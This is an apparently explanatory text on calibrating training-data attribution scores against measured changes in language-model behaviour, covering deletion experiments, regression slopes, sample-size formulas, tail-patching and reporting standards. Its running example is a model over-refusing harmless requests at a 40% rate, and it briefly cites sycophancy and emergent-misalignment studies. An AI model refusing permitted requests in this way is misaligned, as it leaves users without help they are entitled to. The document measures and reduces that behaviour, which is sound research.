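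The underlying method passes a dataset through the model and looks for features that separate accepted from rejected responses. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) checked the method by planting traits in 5% of the examples at each training stage. One trait was mentioning goblins. Goodfire reports that the model then did this in about half of its responses, about ten times the rate expected if behavior were proportional to the data.

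The scale between scores and real effects can be constant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the first step of fine-tuning to predict how far a persona-related margin would later move on different prompts. The correlation was between 0.785 and 0.800 at all six checkpoints, and the slope barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.60 millionths. One conversion factor would therefore have worked for the whole run, but finding it required real training runs. Most of the predicted movement was also not specific to the harmful data, since readings for one fine-tuning task predicted the movement in another nearly as well.

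For reinforcement learning, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula that does give the right size. Let $s$ be 1 if a response shows a trait and 0 otherwise, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how often the model shows the trait is exactly

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

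If 20% of responses are sycophantic and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.10 and the rate rises to 30%. In experiments with a small Qwen model, sums of these estimates over 100 updates closely tracked the measured change in sycophancy. But computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the formula can account for a change only after it has happened. It also doesn't divide that change among the training examples.

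## Calibrating scores against behavioral change

Very few attribution scores have a tested conversion into percentage-point changes in model behavior. A developer can measure the conversion by retraining the model without each of several sets of training examples and comparing the actual changes in behavior with those predicted from the scores. This takes dozens of training runs, which is practical for LoRA fine-tuning on 25,000 examples but not for pretraining.

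### The procedure

1. **Choose the behavior and the smallest change that matters.** Someone who wants fewer refusals of harmless requests might decide that a fall of less than 5 percentage points isn't worth a new training run. This number determines how many questions and runs the test needs, so it has to come before any results.
2. **Convert the scores into a predicted change for each set.** For influence scores, add up the scores in the set, divide by the number of training examples, reverse the sign, and convert the result from log-probability to a rate, as described below. Cosines have no such units, so the regression in step 5 has to supply the conversion.
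3. **Draw deletion sets of several sizes**, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the data. At each size, include top-ranked sets, random sets and mixtures of the two. With top-ranked sets alone, larger sets nearly always have larger predictions, and the regression can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of deleting more data.
4. **Retrain with shared seeds.** Start every run from the same parameters and take the deleted examples out of a fixed order without reshuffling the rest. In the LoRIF experiments, Li and colleagues did this when they removed ranked text from GPT-2's training corpus. Also decide whether to hold the number of passes or the number of training steps constant, since fewer examples mean fewer steps per pass.
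5. **Regress the measured changes on the predicted ones.**
6. **Check the fitted line on held-out sets** that played no part in the fit.
7. **State the range where the line holds**: the sizes and kinds of sets, the predicted changes, the model and the training recipe.

With twelve sets and five seeds, this takes 60 runs, plus five on the full data. One could fit the line on eight of the sets and check it on the other four.

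### Slope, intercept and residual error

The regression in step 5 fits a straight line:

$$\text{measured fall} = a + b \times \text{predicted fall} + \text{error}.$$

The calibration slope $b$ is how much the measured fall grows for each extra point of predicted fall. The intercept $a$ is the measured fall expected when the predicted fall is zero. The residual error is how far individual sets lie from the line.

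Suppose a model refuses 40% of a set of harmless requests. Its developer picks three top-ranked sets of training examples, whose deletion is predicted to lower the refusal rate by 4, 8 and 12 points. Retraining without each set in turn lowers the rate by 1, 2 and 3 points. A line fitted to the actual falls against the predicted ones has a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of zero, so the scores rank the sets perfectly but overstate every effect by a factor of four. The table shows how other results for the same three predictions would change the fit.

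| Measured falls (points) | Slope | Intercept | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 4, 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, every deletion lowers refusals by 2 points more than the slope predicts, perhaps because all three retrained models had less training. In the third row, the slope is the same as in the first, but the line predicts individual deletions poorly. A developer relying on the line would expect deleting the largest set to work best, but deleting the middle one did.

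The slope of 0.25 also isn't evidence that the scores work until the developer has deleted random sets of the same sizes for comparison. If the three sets contain 2%, 5% and 10% of the data, the falls of 1, 2 and 3 points could come entirely from training on less data. Rosser and Lee found that both-sides framing in OLMo 3 declined just as fast when they removed random data. Subtracting the predicted and measured falls for random sets of the same size from those for the three sets removes most of this effect.

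Random error in the scores can flatten the regression slope below 1 even when the scores aren't too large on average. Scores computed from one model contain some of this error because they depend partly on the model's seed. The flattened slope is still the right one for converting new scores from the same method, but averaging the scores over several models could bring it closer to 1.

To lower refusals by 5 points in the invented example, the developer would need a set with a predicted fall of 20 points. The largest predicted fall tested was 12 points, so 20 is outside the range the data supports. Redundant examples could make a larger deletion much more effective than the line would predict. The effect could also level off, as it did in LoRIF's GPT-2 experiment.

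### From log-probability to a behavior rate

An influence score predicts a change in a measured output, such as the log-probability of a refusal. The developer wants to know the refusal rate, and no general formula connects the two. But each retrained model supplies both numbers, so one can fit a curve to them. A logistic curve is a natural choice because it can't leave the range from 0% to 100%. With $p$ for the refusal rate and $f$ for the mean log-probability of a refusal, the curve is

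$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta f.$$

If the fitted $\beta$ is 2 and a deletion lowers $f$ by 0.1, the log-odds of refusing fall by 0.2. A refusal rate of 50% then drops to 45%, while a rate of 95% drops only to 94%. The same score can therefore predict a drop of 5 points or 1 point, depending on the starting rate.

It helps to check separately whether the scores predict the change in $f$ and whether $f$ tracks the refusal rate. If the scores predict $f$ well but the refusal rate hardly depends on $f$, better curvature estimates won't help, and the developer needs a different measured output. If $f$ tracks the refusal rate closely but the scores don't predict $f$, the scores are the problem. Without both checks, failed deletions like those in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* are hard to explain.

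*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses loss instead of accuracy or similar metrics because loss is defined for every language task and earlier work found that it correlates with those metrics. This makes loss a reasonable basis for ranking training sets, but a correlation doesn't determine $\beta$, which may depend on how the data was changed. Rewriting examples to contain one of 20 stock refusals could make those sentences much more likely with little effect on refusals that are worded differently. A curve fitted to results from deleting examples would then overstate the change in behavior.

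### How many questions a test needs

If a model refuses a share $p$ of all possible questions, the refusal rate measured on $n$ random questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a 40% rate, 100 questions give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points per model. The difference between two models tested on separate sets of 100 questions has a standard error of about 6.9 points, which is larger than any of the drops in the invented example.

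The formula used earlier for seeds also gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

| Fall from a 40% rate | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 350 |
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,300 |
| 1 point | 37,500 |

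Rosser and Lee's 100 questions per behavior could reliably detect a fall from 40% to 22%, but not much less. (They scored answers against a rubric, so the exact numbers for their test differ.)

Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones. Suppose deleting training data changes 10% of the answers from refusal to compliance and 5% from compliance to refusal. The refusal rate falls by 5 points, and the 85% of questions with unchanged answers add no noise to the difference. About 460 questions are then enough to detect this drop.

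Estimating the average effect of a deletion precisely requires many questions. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, an estimate from eight questions has a standard error of at least 7 points, however many answers are sampled for each. Errors by the judge model can also shrink the measured effect. If the judge misses 10% of refusals and flags 10% of other answers as refusals, a real fall of 5 points in the refusal rate will appear as 4, which lowers the calibration slope by a fifth.

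Extra questions don't reduce seed noise. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, one pair detects a real 5-point change only 38% of the time, even with unlimited questions.

All of this limits how precisely the developer can estimate the slope. In the invented example, with 100 questions per model, sampling error alone gives the slope of 0.25 a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 1.9, which is consistent with both perfectly calibrated scores (a slope of 1) and useless ones (a slope of 0). With 1,500 questions, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which rules out a slope of 1 but not a slope of 0. More deletion sets, or sets with a wider range of predictions, would narrow the interval.

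### Tail-patching

Most pretrained models cannot be retrained to calibrate attribution scores. Tail-patching, which Chang and colleagues used to compare TrackStar with word search, is a check that takes much less compute. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, using the original training settings, and measured the change in the answer's probability. They then averaged this change over the top ten passages for each question, testing each passage separately.

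Tail-patching measures the effect of training on a document for one extra step at the end of training. If the model already knows the fact, this effect can be much smaller than the effect of removing the document from the training data. A large effect also doesn't show that the model would lack the fact if the document had never been in the data.

The size of a tail-patch effect also depends on the training step. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ and plain gradient descent, the change in the measured output is

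$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,\nabla f^\top\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

so doubling the learning rate doubles the effect. Li and colleagues could not use the original settings for OLMo 3 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, since the developers had trained both with very large batches on thousands of GPUs. They tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand instead. Each step used 8 documents for OLMo and 48 for Apertus, and the learning rate for OLMo was more than three times as high. LoRIF's best tail-patch scores were 0.99% for OLMo and 0.39% for Apertus, but this doesn't mean that the documents mattered more to OLMo.

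In the search over C4, the passages with the highest unnormalized gradient products raised the answer's probability by only 0.04 points, compared with 1.95 for those with the highest cosines, even though the formula implies that the largest products should have the largest effects. Chang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and suggest that normalization removes noise from the scores. Their optimizer, Adafactor, may also contribute. It limits the size of each update, so a passage with a very long gradient may not get a proportionally larger step.

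Researchers disagree about whether tail-patching at least ranks attribution methods correctly. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between tail-patch scores and LDS across methods and settings, with representation similarity the largest exception. They conclude that tail-patching can substitute for LDS on models too large to retrain.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason for doubt. In it, they also trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and took one step on the 128 top-ranked passages for each query. They tested four attribution methods, each in its usual form and with a learned weight for each group of parameters.

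| Method | LDS | LDS with learned weights | Tail-patch score (%) | Tail-patch score with learned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 | 5.54 | 6.09 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 | 7.77 | 7.88 |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 0.129 | 6.34 | 6.54 |
| Gradient product | 0.063 | 0.092 | 4.66 | 5.60 |
| Random passages | n/a | n/a | 0.39 | n/a |

EK-FAC was the best method by LDS but only third by tail-patching. However, the learned weights improved each method's results on both measures. Tail-patching may therefore be better for tuning one method than for choosing between methods. This would fit the LoRIF result, where many of the points were different settings of the same few methods. Tail-patching also tests only the top of the ranking, whereas LDS uses the scores of all training examples.

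Tail-patching is harder to use for behavior rates because a single training step usually changes them very little. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points from a 40% rate would take nearly four million questions per model. A developer would have to measure a log-probability instead and convert it to a behavior rate using a curve fitted to retrained models, which still requires some retraining.

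### Small proxy models

Another way to save compute is to retrain a small model and hope that the results carry over to a large one. Sun and colleagues did this on a large scale with AirRep, a text encoder that learns its attribution scores from retraining results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 random sets of 1,000 examples and recorded each model's loss on validation examples. They then trained the 30-million-parameter encoder to predict which of two sets would give the lower loss on a given example.

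On four instruction datasets kept out of the encoder's training, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. Much of the gain came from how AirRep combines examples. It gives more weight to the examples in a set that are most strongly related to the query, rather than adding up fixed scores. With a plain average, its LDS was 0.20.

The same AirRep encoder also ranked training sets for larger Qwen models, up to seven billion parameters, about as well as the best gradient-based methods, even though it used no retraining results from those models. This is good evidence that rankings can carry over between model sizes, at least within one model family and for random training sets.

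AirRep's scores have no natural scale, because Sun and colleagues standardized the losses for each validation example and trained the encoder only on comparisons. AirRep's results therefore aren't evidence that effect sizes carry over from a small model to a large one. If deleting a set lowered refusals by 10 points in the small model and 2 points in the large one, AirRep could still rank every set correctly for both. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 language tasks, and the resulting models did about as well as those trained on all the data, but this test also depends only on the ranking.

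A small model may also lack the behavior. If it never refuses, removing training data can't lower its refusal rate, and its loss on a sample refusal may depend on different training examples than a larger model's refusals do. A sensible compromise is to fit the line on the small model, then retrain the large model without three or four of the same sets. If the effects on the large model are consistently a fifth the size of those on the small model, the developer can apply that factor to other sets of the same kind. If the ratio isn't consistent, the small model is useful at most for ranking the sets.

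### One-off group deletions

For a single decision, the developer may not need a calibration line, because deleting the suspect group and retraining measures the effect of the planned change directly. With one shared seed, this takes three runs: one on all the data, one without the group, and one without a random group of the same size. Repeating the runs with a few more seeds shows whether the difference is larger than the training noise.

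It makes sense to first test the largest deletion acceptable to the developer. If removing the top-ranked 25% of examples lowers refusals by less than the smallest change that matters, smaller top-ranked sets are unlikely to do better, and there is little point in calibrating the scores for deletion. Replacing the responses might still work, as it did for the date-related prompts in Google DeepMind's Gemini experiment.

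A successful group deletion doesn't show how much any one document contributed or what deleting half of the group would do, since some of the documents may be redundant. A single result also can't determine both the slope and the intercept of a line relating scores to behavioral change. Testing many groups takes many retraining runs. The LoRIF experiments needed 480 for ranked removals from GPT-2's corpus. A developer who wants to change one behavior needs far fewer because they can delete one set for all prompts.

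### Detectability and size of change

The effect of deleting training data can be highly statistically significant but too small to matter. With about 150,000 questions per model, for example, a test would reliably detect a fall in the refusal rate from 40% to 39.5%.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, report both quantities for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. For each of three image datasets, they generated 20 images, deleted the training images that an attribution method ranked highest for those images, and retrained the model with the same seed. They then generated the 20 images again from the same starting noise. After random deletions, similarity to the original images was only 2% to 3% lower, so a much larger change is probably due to which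 training images were missing.

They measured effect size as the average percentage change in similarity. They measured detectability as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that an image regenerated after a targeted deletion is less similar to its original than one regenerated after a random deletion. An AUC of 0.5 means the two kinds of deletion can't be told apart. The table shows both figures, averaged over four similarity measures, for their gradient-based method TID and for TIDE, a faster method trained to reproduce TID's rankings.

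| Method | Dataset | Change in similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | CIFAR-10 | −16.3% | 0.858 |
| TIDE | MS-COCO | −16.3% | 0.748 |
| TIDE | ArtBench-10 | −13.7% | 0.850 |
| TID | MS-COCO | −19.4% | 0.783 |
| TID | ArtBench-10 | −19.3% | 0.889 |

TIDE's deletions caused the same average change on CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO but were much easier to detect on CIFAR-10. The change on ArtBench-10 was smaller than on MS-COCO but easier to detect.

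This can happen because AUC depends on how much the results vary between images as well as on the average change. If both groups of similarities follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, and their averages differ by $d$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A difference of 10 points gives an AUC of 0.92 when $s$ is 5, and 0.64 when $s$ is 20.

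AUC also rises with the amount of data deleted, so it means little without the size of the deletion. When Liu and colleagues increased the share of training images removed for each query from 1% to 5%, TIDE's AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.784 to 0.938.

Even in this study, the size of the deletion varied by method. Each method chose the top 2% of training images for each of the 20 queries, and Liu and colleagues removed all of that method's choices together. Because the choices overlapped, the total was between 21% and 32% of the data for the attribution methods and 33% for the random control. Methods with less overlap between queries removed more data, which may have helped their AUC. Pooling top-ranked documents over many prompts creates the same problem. Going further down each list until all methods have removed the same number of documents would solve it.

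The study also shows why design choices that improve rankings can make effect sizes harder to predict. TID rescales its gradients to length one, and restoring their original lengths lowered the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.783. Adding a leverage correction, which is essential for estimating effect sizes in small regressions, changed the AUC by less than 1%. TID also squares the similarity between gradients, so its scores don't show the direction of a change. These choices are sensible for finding important images, but a developer who wants to predict a fall in refusals would need a signed score and a fitted slope.

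### What to report

A report of an attribution result should state:

- the behavior, its starting rate, the number of test questions, and how the answers were judged;
- which examples were deleted or rewritten, how many there were, and whether the retrained model had fewer training steps;
- the predicted change and how it was calculated from the scores;
- the measured change in percentage points, with an interval that covers both questions and seeds;
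- the effect of removing equally many random examples;
- the slope, the intercept, the typical error on held-out sets, and the range of predictions tested;
- any measure of detectability, such as a p-value or an AUC, separately from the size of the change.

For the invented example, with some more details made up, such a report could read: "Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents lowered refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 37%, with a 95% interval of 1 to 5 points for the fall. The fall predicted from the scores was 12 points. Deleting a random 10% lowered refusals by 0.2 points. We used 1,500 questions and trained the models with the same five seeds for the same number of steps. Across predicted falls of 4 to 12 points, a line fitted to actual against predicted falls had a slope of 0.25 and an intercept close to zero, with a typical error of 1 point on held-out sets. We did not test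 larger deletions or other models."
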